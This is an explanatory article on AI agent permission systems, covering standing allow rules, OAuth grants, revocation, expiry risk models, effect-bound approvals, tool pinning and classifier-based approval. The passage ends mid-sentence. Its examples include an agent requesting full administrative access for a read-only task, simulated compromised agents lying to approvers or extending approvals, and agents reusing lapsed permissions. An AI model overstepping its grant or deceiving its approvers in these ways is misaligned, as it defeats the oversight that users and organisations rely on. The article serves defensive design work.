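# Mistaken approvals and revocation in AI agent permission systems

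## How one approval becomes a standing grant

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. A coding agent, for instance, reads a project's files, edits them, runs the tests, checks the results, and repeats these steps until the job is finished or someone stops it. The model acts through tools, which might run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), edit files, or post to a company's chat. Because tools can delete things and send data elsewhere, most agents have a permission system that allows an action, blocks it, or holds it until a person approves it.

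An approval is a person's yes to an agent's request. Many permission systems also let the person give a longer-lasting yes, which the system records as a grant. A grant that stays in force after the action or task it was given for is a standing grant. How much a standing grant permits depends heavily on the product, and often on a pattern that the person did not write.

### From proposal to execution

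The model only produces text, some of which is a structured request containing the name of a tool and its inputs, such as the command `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. The program around the model, usually called the harness, receives the request and decides what to do with it. Sharma and Shah (2026) describe this division in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, a proposal for a software layer to manage agents, as "Reasoning proposes. Execution enforces." They want ordinary deterministic code to do the enforcing because the model may be wrong or under someone else's influence. Anthropic similarly says of its coding agent, Claude Code, that instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

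Claude Code checks each request against its saved deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. The first match decides, so a narrow allow rule can't create an exception to a broad deny rule. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, gets a similar result by applying the strictest matching rule, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. In OpenCode, an open-source agent, the last matching rule wins, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), which studied the source code of eleven coding agents. These precedence rules determine whether a new deny rule overrides an earlier approval. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists an old "always allow" overriding a newer deny rule among the failures a harness should not have.

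If no rule already allows or blocks the action and the agent is in a manual mode, the person sees a prompt. Anthropic's example shows a description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, and four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for `npm test *`; yes, and switch to auto mode; no. If the person approves, the harness runs the command and returns the output to the model. If the person refuses, the model receives the refusal and may try another approach.

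Increasingly, a classifier, which is a second model that judges each action, decides whether to approve an agent's actions instead of a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced this arrangement, called auto mode, as the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from August 2026. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, a classifier-based mode became the recommended default in Cursor, a code editor built around agents, in May 2026, and a person gets a prompt mainly when the agent persists with something the classifier blocked. Microsoft's editor, VS Code, still starts in manual mode unless an organization sets it otherwise. Saved rules still apply under a classifier, because both Claude Code and Cursor check them first. With one exception, discussed below, a call that matches an allow rule runs without going to the classifier.

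### What each answer leaves behind

A plain "yes" to `npm test` runs the tests once, and the prompt appears again the next time the model tries to run them. Choosing "Don't ask again" saves the rule `Bash(npm test *)`, where Bash is the name of the shell tool and the asterisk stands for any text. From then on, the harness runs any command that matches the rule without asking the user.

Products store the rule in different places. The entries below follow each company's documentation, including Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* for VS Code and Cursor's *permissions.json reference*. The Codex entry describes the product as of May 2026.

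| Product | Where a lasting yes to a command goes | Where it applies afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code | `.claude/settings.local.json`, at the root of the project's repository | Future sessions anywhere in that repository |
| OpenAI's Codex | `~/.codex/rules/default.rules`, in the user's home folder | That user's future runs |
| Microsoft's VS Code | The user setting `chat.tools.terminal.autoApprove` | Future sessions on the same machine, including after a restart |
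| Cursor | The allowlist in the app's settings; people can also write one in `permissions.json` | For the file: every project or one project, depending on which copy holds the rule |

None of these rule formats has a field for an end date, so a rule lasts until someone removes it. A Codex rule, for example, consists of a pattern, a decision, an optional justification and two lists of test examples. Claude Code has a command that lists every rule and the file it came from, and VS Code has one that clears all saved approvals, but a person has to think of running them.

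Some longer-lasting approvals end on their own. An approval to edit files in Claude Code lapses when the session closes, and VS Code offers an "in this Session" choice beside "Always Allow". GitLab, which hosts software projects and sells an agent called Duo, first built approvals that reset with each session, then planned to save them to disk. GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions* explains that users should not have to start from scratch every time. That work is paused.

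When a person approves one command, the tool or the agent determines how broadly the saved approval applies. VS Code suggests either the exact command or a prefix such as `npm run build`, which covers that command with any further arguments. OpenCode uses a dictionary of about 130 entries, written by a language model, that sets how many words of a command to keep. For git, the standard version control program, the number is two, so a standing approval of one commit is saved as `git commit *`. In Codex, the agent may propose the prefix itself, and OpenAI tells users to review the suggestion carefully. Claude Code splits a compound command into its parts and can save up to five separate rules from a single click. GitLab's *Duo should remember command/tool approvals* proposes a narrower grant that remembers only the exact command and its arguments. Cursor allows a much broader one, since the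 entry `git` in its allowlist covers every git command.

### A harmless Python script

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove duplicate rows from a spreadsheet. The agent writes a short Python script and asks to run `python dedupe.py sales.csv`. The user reads the script, finds nothing wrong with it, and says yes with "don't ask again". What the user has now permitted depends entirely on the rule that the harness saves:

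- `python dedupe.py sales.csv` permits that command and no other.
- `python dedupe.py *` permits the script with any input.
- `python *` permits any Python program, including programs that nobody has written yet.

When a user approves a command, the resulting rule permits every command it matches, including ones the user has not judged. An exact rule matches only the approved command, so it permits nothing else. The rule `python *` has no useful limit, because a Python program can delete files, open network connections and start other programs. GitHub warns users of its command-line agent that a shell command can do anything their user account can do, and the same is true of a Python program. Anthropic calls rules of this kind essentially equivalent in practice to allowing any shell command, and found them common among its users. A wildcard after any other program whose job is to run programs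 has the same effect.

Whether ticking one box can create the widest rule depends on the product. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can display everything the option would allow, so a user who has a `python *` rule either saw that pattern on the screen or typed it into the settings. In Codex, a code change titled *chore(core) Restrict model-suggested rules (#11671)* stops the program from showing users certain prefixes that the model suggests, including bare `python` and `python3`. It doesn't affect existing rules.

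Claude Code's auto mode, the exception mentioned above, goes further and ignores broad interpreter rules while it is on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that otherwise the classifier would never see the commands most able to do damage, and says that any list of such rules will be incomplete. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. The vendors plainly know about the Python problem, but their fixes mostly narrow what new prompts offer or suspend old rules temporarily, so a `python *` rule that someone saved months ago is probably still in the file.

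Even the exact rule allows more than the user approved. Claude Code's rules match the text of a command, which here includes the file's name but not its contents. The user approved `dedupe.py` as it was that day, but the rule would still allow the command after the file changed.

### Other kinds of standing grant

Allow rules are the easiest standing grants to inspect, since they sit in a readable file. Others take more finding.

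The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools, such as ones for reading and updating a company's issue tracker. Once a user registers the server, the harness fetches the list of tools with their descriptions and gives it to the model. Users usually grant permission to call the tools in a separate step, and they can approve all of a server's tools at once. VS Code has a checkbox that trusts every tool from a server, and Cursor accepts wildcards such as `github:*`. A wildcard like this matches whatever tools the server offers, including any added after the user wrote it.

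**Skills.** A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Installing one lets its author's text steer the agent whenever that kind of task comes up. Skills can also carry their own list of permitted tools, and *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* counts it as a failure if that list bypasses a deny rule. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what agents retain between tasks, describes another kind of skill, which the agent distils from its own past successes. The agent may later replay such a skill in a situation it no longer fits.

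**OAuth grants.** OAuth is the standard that lets a user authorize one application to act on their account in another. The agent's application sends the user to the other service, such as a mail provider, which shows what the application wants to do (read mail, perhaps also send it) and asks for consent. Once the user consents, the provider issues an access token, a credential that typically works for a short time, and often a refresh token, which lasts much longer. When the access token expires, the application uses the refresh token to get a new one without asking the user again. One consent can therefore support months of access. The provider stores part of this grant, so deleting an allow rule on a laptop does not affect that part. One of the first examples Ding and colleagues give of stored state that has acquired authority is a cached credential that works long after the user meant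 it to lapse.

An agent can write a script or a small server, get a person's approval, and keep it as a tool for later tasks. The spreadsheet script becomes such a tool if the harness registers it. The agent then both writes and uses the tool, and unless the harness ties the approval to the tool's contents, a later edit changes what the grant permits without a new approval request.

Users can also inherit grants that someone else wrote. A project may include its own allow rules, and Cursor advises teams to commit the file containing them so that colleagues get the same rules. Claude Code applies a project's allow rules only after the user accepts a dialog saying that they trust the folder. The dialog lists the rules, and accepting it can approve many of them at once.

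### Two senses of "capability", and listing against authorizing

In everyday talk about agents, a capability is something an agent is able and permitted to do, such as sending mail. In the older and stricter sense used in computer security, a capability is an unforgeable token that both names a resource and permits its use. An allow rule is not a capability in the strict sense, because the agent holds no token and the harness looks up the rule at every call. An OAuth access token comes closer, since the service will usually accept it from whoever presents it. Sharma and Shah use the word in an intermediate sense, for a record of which tools an agent may call, on which resources and within which limits. They store these records with the tool definitions in a capability registry.

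Listing a tool is easy to confuse with authorizing its use when the two are kept together. Listing a tool shows the model its name and description, so the model can request it. Authorizing its use means the harness will carry out the request. Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* describes separate controls for these. One panel turns tools on or off, and the approval settings determine whether the tools' actions need review. The selection of tools also persists across windows and can affect other sessions.

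Denying a tool outright can also hide it from the agent. In GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, the agent can see a tool set to "Always Ask" but needs a person's approval for each use, while "Always Deny" hides the tool. Claude Code likewise hides a tool from the model if a deny rule names the whole tool. If the rule names only some uses, such as `Bash(rm *)`, the tool stays visible and the harness blocks the matching calls. Knowing that a tool is visible therefore isn't enough to know what the agent may do with it.

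### Three kinds of mistaken grant

Some grants are harmful from the start. For example, a user might install a skill that contains instructions to send the project's files to a stranger. A careful enough reader might notice those instructions before approving the skill.

Other grants are too broad from the start, such as `python *`. Anthropic reports a case from its own staff's use of Claude Code in which the agent was asked to set up read-only access to billing and tried to do it with a cloud role that had full administrative control over the account. The classifier blocked it. If a person had approved it, billing access would have worked as intended and nothing would have looked wrong. Checking the command for malice doesn't help much with this kind of mistake, so the reviewer has to check what else the grant covers.

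The remaining kind of mistaken approval is sound when the user gives it but becomes unsafe later. The operator of an MCP server ships an update that changes what a tool does, an attacker takes over the account of the person who maintains a skill, or someone steals a refresh token. The user made no error when approving, so reading the prompt more carefully would not have helped. Ding and colleagues trace the problem to the approval record, because its authority, scope and origin date from the past and people rarely review them.

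A grant can belong to more than one kind. For example, `github:*` may be too broad when someone writes it, and it also covers every later change to the server's tools, including harmful ones.

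## Why a mistaken grant lasts and what its lifetime costs

In June 2025 Context.ai, which sells AI software to businesses, released a consumer workspace in which agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, was not a customer, but at least one of its employees signed up with a work account and granted the product "Allow All" permissions. According to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), Vercel's settings for Google Workspace, Google's mail, file and calendar package for organizations, appear to have let a single employee grant such broad access.

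In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud servers. It hired CrowdStrike, a forensic firm, warned one customer and shut down its consumer product. The intruder had already stolen OAuth tokens belonging to some of the product's users, but Context.ai only worked this out in April, partly from information Vercel supplied. One of those tokens appears to have given access to Vercel's Google Workspace.

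According to a bulletin from Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, moved from there into Vercel's own systems, and read some customers' environment variables. These settings can hold passwords and keys for other services, and a stolen key can keep working until its owner replaces it. Vercel disclosed the breach on April 19, later found a small number of other accounts that the attacker had compromised, and closed the incident on October 16, 2026.

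Neither company's statement gives the date of the grant. It was at most about ten months old when the intruder took the token in March, because the product had launched only about ten months earlier. The statements also leave out whether the employee still used the product by then, exactly what "Allow All" covered, and when anyone withdrew the grant. Vercel finished its clean-up on October 16, and the grant had presumably ended long before. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) quotes Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security, who noticed that a browser extension linked to the app had left Chrome's store on March 27 and that Google had since deleted the account behind the app, but neither event shows when the employee's grant ended.

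Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) puts the attacker's stay at about two months, beginning with malware on a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026. This corrects Trend Micro's earlier account, which dated the original compromise to June 2024 and put the stay at 22 months. The company also notes that nobody has disclosed how the attacker got from the Workspace account into Vercel's internal systems.

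The employee's grant was too broad from the start, and it became harmful when someone stole the token. Closing the product ended the use the employee had in mind, but shutting down Context.ai's servers did not narrow the grant, which was on record at Google, or delete the attacker's copies of the tokens.

### Nothing prompts removal

When an agent needs a permission, it stops and shows a prompt, and people approve the request so that the work can resume. Nothing prompts them to revoke the permission when the task is over, because an unneeded permission doesn't hold up any work.

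*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses its title phrase for access that an agent keeps after the work that justified it has ended. The paper compares two programs that control a coding agent's permissions. Both start the agent with the same permissions and add the same ones at the same moments, but only one withdraws a permission when its subtask closes. In the tests of closure, the agent succeeded at its tasks equally often under both. The programs differed only when the agent tried to reuse a permission after its subtask had closed. The program that withdraws permissions rejected all ten attempts, and the other allowed all ten. Ten attempts in a controlled test don't measure how often agents do this in ordinary work, but they show why leftover access is easy to miss, since a team that checked only whether the work got done would have had no reason to prefer either program.

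When an employee leaves, the employer has a dependable occasion to remove their access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes revocation as harder for agents than for departing staff. It recommends revoking access after events such as the end of a task, a cancelled workflow, the removal of a tool, a change of prompt or model, a leaked credential, tampering with the agent's memory, or an unusual pattern of calls. Most of these happen without the approver hearing about them. For example, a vendor can replace the model behind an agent, and nobody asks the person who approved the agent's access months earlier whether the approval still makes sense.

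*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that limiting permission to the current task has been the stated ideal of access control since a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. Companies settled for permissions attached to a job role because nobody could reissue a person's access for every task. A standing grant to an agent is the same compromise, but the paper argues that agents no longer need it because their tasks arrive as text that software can read.

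Some actions that seem to revoke an app's access leave it in place. Deleting an app from a phone doesn't end its access to the user's Google account, though people assume it does. Signing out doesn't end the access either. *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) explains that, in Google's cloud service, the browser session only starts the authorization, and the application's refresh token then works independently of that session. Microsoft's *Detect and Remediate Illicit Consent Grants* warns that neither resetting the password nor requiring multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at sign-in) is effective against malicious applications that trick users into consenting.

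Whether a refresh token expires on its own depends on the provider. The OAuth 2.0 standard has no binding language on expiration, according to *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (2025), a draft circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the standard. Under Google's rules, as described in the 2019 account, a refresh token expires after six months without use. This removes dormant grants, but an agent that checks a mailbox every night would keep its token valid indefinitely, as would a thief who used the token occasionally. Spotify instead set a fixed limit, described in *Introducing refresh token expiration* (2026), that requires users to sign in again after six months. The limit has applied to new apps since June 18, 2026 and to older ones since July 20.

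### Why nobody notices

If nothing prompts anyone to remove a grant, somebody has to notice that it is bad. The record of what the grant has done usually doesn't help, though it is the obvious place to look.

A thief with a valid token makes the same sort of request as the application the user approved, so there is no need for a password and no suspicious login to catch. Trend Micro observes that such intrusions use legitimate application permissions, which rarely set off standard alarms. SecurityBrief UK quotes Yagub Rahimov, chief executive of Polygraf AI, as saying that the Vercel attacker used a valid token as its permissions allowed. Investigators can also run out of evidence, because many Google Workspace subscriptions keep OAuth audit logs for only six months by default.

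When a grant is merely too broad, the excess may never appear in activity logs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that excess authority persists because its holders mostly never use it. The figures it collects include a cloud-security vendor's finding that accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more privilege than they needed. To find the unused permissions, an administrator has to compare what each account may do with what it actually does.

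Allow rules make this slightly worse. A saved rule stops later prompts, as intended, but the user is most likely to reconsider the grant when prompted.

Mistaken grants can also last because people forget them. Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, asked 214 people to install a browser extension that read the list of apps with access to their Google accounts. Of these, 143 had at least one third-party app, not counting services that only used Google for sign-in. The survey showed each of them up to three of their apps: the newest, the oldest and one picked at random. A third couldn't recall authorizing at least one of these apps, and about half hadn't known that at least one could access data in their account.

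The study found no sign that people forget old grants more often than recent ones. Participants recalled their oldest app 81% of the time and their newest 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. People also keep older apps because they use them, which would help recall, but many seem never to have paid much attention to the grant in the first place. One participant said they had considered little before consenting because the request was a pop-up.

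Of the people with apps, 56% said they "rarely" reviewed which services had access, and 24% said "never". Yet 43% wanted to remove at least one app after the survey showed them the list. These people had left the app's access in place because nobody had asked them about it. The sample was young and recruited online, the accounts were personal, and it is easier to say you would remove an app than to remove it. The researchers treat such answers as a possible upper bound on what people would do.

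At work, the approver may also have left. If a developer commits a broad allow rule to a project's shared settings and then changes jobs, the rule stays with the project, and the colleagues who inherit it don't know what it was for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends that organizations register an owner and a business purpose for every agent, so that someone can explain what such a rule was for.

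Even a diligent successor has to know where to look, because the records are scattered among different products' settings and the account pages of every connected service. SecurityBrief UK reports that connections between work accounts and AI software often persist long after setup and remain largely invisible to central security teams. Vercel, for example, had bought nothing from Context.ai, so a security team going through a list of suppliers would have had no reason to check on Context.ai. Trend Micro thinks companies should treat each authorized OAuth application as a supplier, reviewing it at the start and reauthorizing it at intervals.

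Research on agents has a similar gap. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works for their survey of persistent state and found that the literature focuses more on accumulating and retrieving stored state than on governing or removing it.

### How common the broad rules are

In June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had manually created a Bash allow rule, according to figures published by Anthropic. Five percent had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had interpreter rules such as `python:*` or `node:*`, which are nearly as permissive.

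If all three percentages count the same active users, about 97% of the people with a Bash allow rule had one that permits nearly anything. People probably write such broad rules because narrow ones save little trouble. A coding agent runs Python constantly, with a different script or different arguments each time, so a rule for one exact command would rarely match the next.

The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for a Bash command or used the mode that bypasses permission checks, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

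These figures count people. They don't measure how old the rules are, how often anyone deletes one, or how many have led to harm, though most probably haven't. Anthropic published the figures in an article arguing for auto mode, and they date from before that mode became the default. Still, they show that very broad standing grants are common among users of a leading coding agent, so how long a bad one lasts matters a good deal.

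### The cost of a long life

A simple model shows how risk depends on that time. Suppose an organization creates harmful grants at an average rate of c per day, and someone notices and removes each one at a rate of n per day. If noticing takes 180 days on average, n is 1/180, and a harmful grant has roughly a 1 in 180 chance of removal on any given day, however old it is. The inputs here and below are round numbers chosen for illustration.

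After t days, a fraction e^(-nt) of the harmful grants made on a given day is still in force. Adding up that fraction over all future days gives a mean life of 1/n, which is 180 days in the example. The number of live harmful grants, L, settles when they are removed as fast as they are made. Removals happen at a rate of nL and new harmful grants at a rate of c, so L = c/n. An organization that makes one harmful grant every 30 days would therefore have six in force at any time.

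Now let every grant expire T days after it was made. No grant can outlive T, so the sum stops there:

mean life = (1 - e^(-nT)) / n

With T at 30 days, mean life falls from 180 days to about 27.6, and the number live at once falls from six to a little under one. The new mean is close to 30 because, under these assumptions, about 85% of harmful grants reach their expiry date before anyone notices them. Expiry removes them anyway, which is its appeal, but the organization never learns that it made a mistake.

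Mean life measures the cost well if the damage builds up day by day, as when an intruder reads new mail every morning. Often a single misuse is enough. Let h be the rate at which the first misuse arrives. Misuse and removal are then in a race, and the chance that misuse wins is its share of the combined rate, h/(h+n). An expiry date adds the condition that the misuse has to come before T:

chance of misuse = h/(h+n) × (1 - e^(-(h+n)T))

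If a mistaken grant takes, on average, a year to be misused and 180 days to be noticed, the chance that misuse comes first is 33%. If the grant expires after 30 days, the chance falls to about 7%. If misuse takes one day on average, the chance is about 99% with or without the expiry date, because almost all the harm happens in the first week. The table gives some intermediate cases and adds an expiry of 180 days, about the limit Spotify chose.

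| Mean time to misuse | No expiry | Expiry after 180 days | Expiry after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 30 days | 86% | 86% | 59% |
| 90 days | 67% | 63% | 26% |
| 365 days | 33% | 26% | 7% |

*Chance that someone misuses a harmful grant before it ends, if noticing takes 180 days on average. Illustrative inputs.*

A six-month expiry is a weak limit here, even against slow misuse, because by then most of the grants that anyone would soon notice or misuse have already been noticed or misused. An expiry period makes little difference unless it is short compared with both the time it takes to notice a mistaken grant and the time it takes to misuse one.

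Finding bad grants sooner can reduce the risk about as much as expiry does. If the organization had no expiry but found its bad grants in 30 days on average, the chance of misuse in the slow case would be 7.6%, nearly the same as with the 30-day expiry. Neither remedy helps much in the fast case. To get the one-day figure down to 7% by expiry alone, the grant would have to end within about two hours, which amounts to a permission for a single task. When expiry is measured in weeks, a smaller scope helps against fast misuse by limiting the damage.

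Damage can go into the formula too. Call the average damage from one misuse D; it can't exceed the grant's blast radius. Then the expected damage per day is:

c × h/(h+n) × (1 - e^(-(h+n)T)) × D

One harmful grant every 30 days is about twelve a year. In the slow case, these lead to about four misuses a year without expiry and slightly less than one with it. Of the four remedies in dispute, better approvals lower c, expiry shortens T, faster revocation raises n, and narrower capabilities lower D. Narrower capabilities may also lower c, since some grants are mistaken only because they are too broad. Expected damage is proportional to c and D, so halving either one halves the damage whatever the other values are. The benefit of shortening T or raising n depends heavily on how soon misuse occurs.

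### Where the model could mislead

The 180 days for noticing is a guess, but we can check it roughly against the Google study. Balash and colleagues found that third-party apps had held their access for 285 days on average, with a median of 142. If people removed apps at a constant rate and had been adding them steadily, the average age of the live grants would equal the average lifetime of a grant. So 180 days is the right order of magnitude for how long people leave an app connected. The study is weaker evidence about harmful grants, because owners wanted to keep most of the apps in it.

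The same figures suggest that the rate isn't constant. With a constant rate, a mean of 285 days would give a median of about 198, well above the observed median. Probably some grants end quickly and others last for years (the oldest in the study had lasted 2,519 days). Expiry looks slightly better if the rate varies in this way. For example, if people notice half of the harmful grants in 30 days on average and the other half in 330, the overall mean is still 180 days, but a 30-day expiry cuts mean life to about 24 days, compared with 27.6 in the simple model.

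The model also treats misuse and noticing as independent, but they often aren't, because misuse is one of the main ways people find out about a problem. Context.ai, for example, learned of its stolen tokens from the company that a thief had attacked with one of them. This doesn't change the chance that misuse comes first, since the discovery happens afterwards, but it does mean that n may be very low until something goes wrong. Different grants don't fail independently of each other either. Vercel warned that the compromise of Context.ai's app could have affected hundreds of users across many organizations. The formula might give the right average number of misuses even if the losses arrive all at once.

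This model assumes that nobody renews a grant. If people renewed expired grants without reviewing them, each renewal would restart the expiry period, and the mean lifetime would rise back towards 180 days.

The formulas' largest simplification is to assume that a grant is harmful from the day it is made. The grant at Vercel became far more dangerous when a thief got hold of the token. Expiry helps more with that sort of mistake. If grants last 30 days and the compromise falls at a random point in that time, the grant has 15 days left on average, and occasional early removal lowers the mean exposure to about 14 days. Tokens that have already expired are also useless to the thief, so the grant's undisclosed date matters. Under a 30-day limit, the employee's token would have expired by the time of the theft unless the employee had made or renewed the grant within the previous month. Under a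 six-month limit like Spotify's, it would have expired only if the grant dated from before about September 2025.

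## The case for better approvals

Revoking a grant stops later actions, but it can't recall a file that an agent has already sent to a stranger or make a stolen password secret again. Some designers therefore want to rely mainly on the approval step. If a person refuses a bad request, nobody has to find and revoke a grant later or repair the damage.

Under the formula for expected damage, the case for better approvals is strongest when misuse comes quickly. Suppose misuse takes one day on average and noticing a mistaken grant takes 180. Preventing half of the mistaken grants halves the damage. Expiry alone would do as well only if grants ended after about 17 hours, and revocation alone only if someone noticed each bad grant in about a day on average.

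All this assumes that approvals catch mistakes, but ordinary prompts often don't. In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, most approved a plainly dangerous command. Defenders of the view reply that most prompts give people little information to judge by. The agent may have written the prompt's text, the tool may change after it is approved, and one click may save a rule much broader than the action shown. Designers have proposed a remedy for each of these faults.

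### Approving the exact effect

European rules for remote payments tie an approval to what the customer saw. The code that the customer enters works only for a particular amount and payee, and becomes invalid if either changes. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply the same idea to agents under the name effect binding. They built a gateway, a program on a separate machine that stands between the agent and its tools. An action that needs approval goes through these steps:

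1. The agent sends the gateway a tool call, such as an email with its recipients, subject and text.
2. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form, with full file paths and every recipient listed, and stores it. It also computes a cryptographic hash of the stored text. This is a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the text changes, and finding two texts with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.
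3. The gateway builds an approval card from the stored call and displays it on the user's phone. The agent's own explanation appears only in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.
4. If the user approves, the phone signs a message containing the hash, using a key that the agent can't reach.
5. The gateway runs the stored call once. If the agent sends different details after the approval, the hashes don't match and nothing runs.

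The card is meant to help the user catch requests that are harmful or too broad from the start, by giving an account of the action that the agent didn't write. The last step is a check at the commit point, the last moment when a system can withhold an action's effect. This check guarantees that the approved action is the one that runs. Existing products often lack this guarantee. Kodathala and colleagues could measure binding, or how firmly an approval is tied to its action, in eight approval mechanisms from agent software. Three had firm binding, one had partial binding, and the other four allowed the action to change after the user approved it.

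To test the card, the researchers had 15 language models act as approvers for 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they read only the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. They refused none of the harmless requests with the description, but 16% with the card. In most of these refusals, the models cited placeholder text that the researchers had put in the test messages. Excluding those refusals, the rate would be about 2%.

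No people took part, so the evidence on human approvers comes from simulations. In 609 cases, the researchers had a compromised agent lie about what it was doing. A simulated approver that compared the display with the task approved 54% of the harmful actions when the agent wrote the display, and 3% with the card. Another simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen. Its rate stayed at 54% with the card, and fell to 5% only when the researchers removed the explanation box. The box didn't mislead the language models in this way, but a designer who doubts that people will read the card has good reason to leave the agent's text off it.

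Using a phone had no measurable benefit over showing a trusted card on the agent's own computer, although none of the experiments tampered with that computer's display.

Effect binding works most naturally for one action at a time, which leaves no standing grant. If a user ticks "allow similar", the gateway writes the grant itself and keeps it narrow, so this process couldn't produce a rule like `python *`. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses stay fixed at their approved values. Amounts can vary up to a cap, and free text can vary up to a set length. The grant covers one tool in one session, for a limited number of uses and a limited time.

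Even so, carelessly approving a narrow standing grant does more harm than carelessly approving a single request. In one simulation, an agent tried to extend an earlier approval to a new recipient. An approver who said yes to 30% of requests without reading them let this through 30% of the time when the system offered no standing grants. With the "allow similar" option, the figure rose to 70%, because carelessly approving a grant also approved its later uses. A more attentive simulated approver let it through 20% of the time without the option and 0% with it. The safety of even well-built standing grants therefore depends on how carefully people make them.

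### Asking again when the tool changes

A tool may change after a user approves it, however carefully the user read the prompt. A harness can check for this with what security engineers call pinning, which means saving a hash of the tool's definition along with the grant and comparing hashes whenever the definition arrives again.

Suppose an MCP server offers a tool called `get_invoice`, with the description "Fetches one invoice from the accounts system." A user approves it and chooses not to be asked again. The harness writes out the tool's whole definition, including its name, description and accepted inputs, in a standard order. It then computes the SHA-256 hash of that text and stores this hash, A, with the grant.

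A week later the harness fetches the tool list again, and the only change is that the description now reads "Fetches every invoice from the accounts system." The harness hashes the new definition and gets B. Even a one-word change produces a different hash, so B doesn't match A, and the harness suspends the grant. The next call to `get_invoice` doesn't run, and the user sees the old and new descriptions. If the user approves the new one, B replaces A in the record. Otherwise the tool stays off.

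That single word could matter a good deal, because the model relies on the description to decide how to use the tool. MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026), a note from an operator of MCP tools, points out that rewording a description changes how the model uses a tool even if the inputs stay the same. The hash also has to cover more than the user saw. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a small personal project, jkelly-dev1 found that hashing only what the approval dialog displayed caught one of eight changes.

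*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that tool publishers give each tool definition a version number and sign it with a private key. The user's software checks the signature, then compares the version and hash with those it stored at the last approval. A new version needs a new approval. If the content has changed but the version number hasn't, the software logs possible tampering and asks the user again. Whether an older version is allowed depends on a policy. The signed definition also lists the permissions the tool needs, so the user can see when an update requires more. A harness can pin hashes on its own, but signatures require client software to check them and publishers to manage keys, which is a lot to ask of a large, loosely connected group of tool makers.

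The MCP specification requires none of this. In the July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to change its tools over time and recommends that servers supporting change notices send them to subscribed clients. It also recommends that applications show people which tools the model can use and give them a way to deny calls. None of these recommendations covers asking for approval again when an approved tool's definition changes. The definition also has no field for a hash or version number. A proposal to require servers to publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool was still open on May 1, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), and the July text on tools doesn't include it.

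The notices are also a weak safeguard by themselves, because they come from the server whose tool has changed, and a malicious operator has no reason to send one. *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) recommends that clients show users the original tool descriptions and alert them if those change. Client makers can do this without waiting for a new standard.

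Cursor made a repair of this kind in 2025. It had asked users to approve an MCP server's entry in a project's configuration, but, according to Cyber Security News, the approval was tied to the entry's name and remained valid when the contents changed. Someone with permission to edit a shared project could therefore change what an approved entry ran without other users getting a new prompt. The official vulnerability record for CVE-2025-54136, MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), rates the flaw's severity 7.2 out of 10 and lists version 1.3 as the fix. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the flaw that August and reported no known exploitation.

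Check Point Research found the flaw and reported it to Cursor on July 16, and Cursor released a fixed version on July 29. In Check Point's tests of that version, any change to the configuration, even one added space, triggered a new prompt. The case supports tying approvals to contents, and it suggests that the fix takes little work when the approved item is a file the harness can read.

### Judging each action

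A saved rule approves actions that nobody has seen yet. The harness could instead save no rules and require a decision on each action as it comes up. Few people would put up with making every decision themselves, so Claude Code's auto mode has a classifier make them.

Auto mode ignores broad interpreter rules like `python *`, as well as rules that allow any shell command or the run commands of package managers (programs that install and launch other software). Narrow rules, such as one for running a code formatter, still apply.

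Auto mode protects the user from an old mistaken grant without revoking it, so the broad rules return in other modes. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes a setup command that saves a new configuration, then offers to remove some of the rules that auto mode ignores. Another setting sends every shell command to the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue the classifier into a bad decision, much as Kodathala and colleagues keep the agent's words out of the main part of their card. A fast filter, instructed to block if in doubt, checks each action first. Only the actions it flags go to a slower stage, which reasons about whether the user authorized them. For example, if a user says "clean up old branches" and the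 agent tries to delete a batch of branches from the shared server, the classifier should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates on three datasets:

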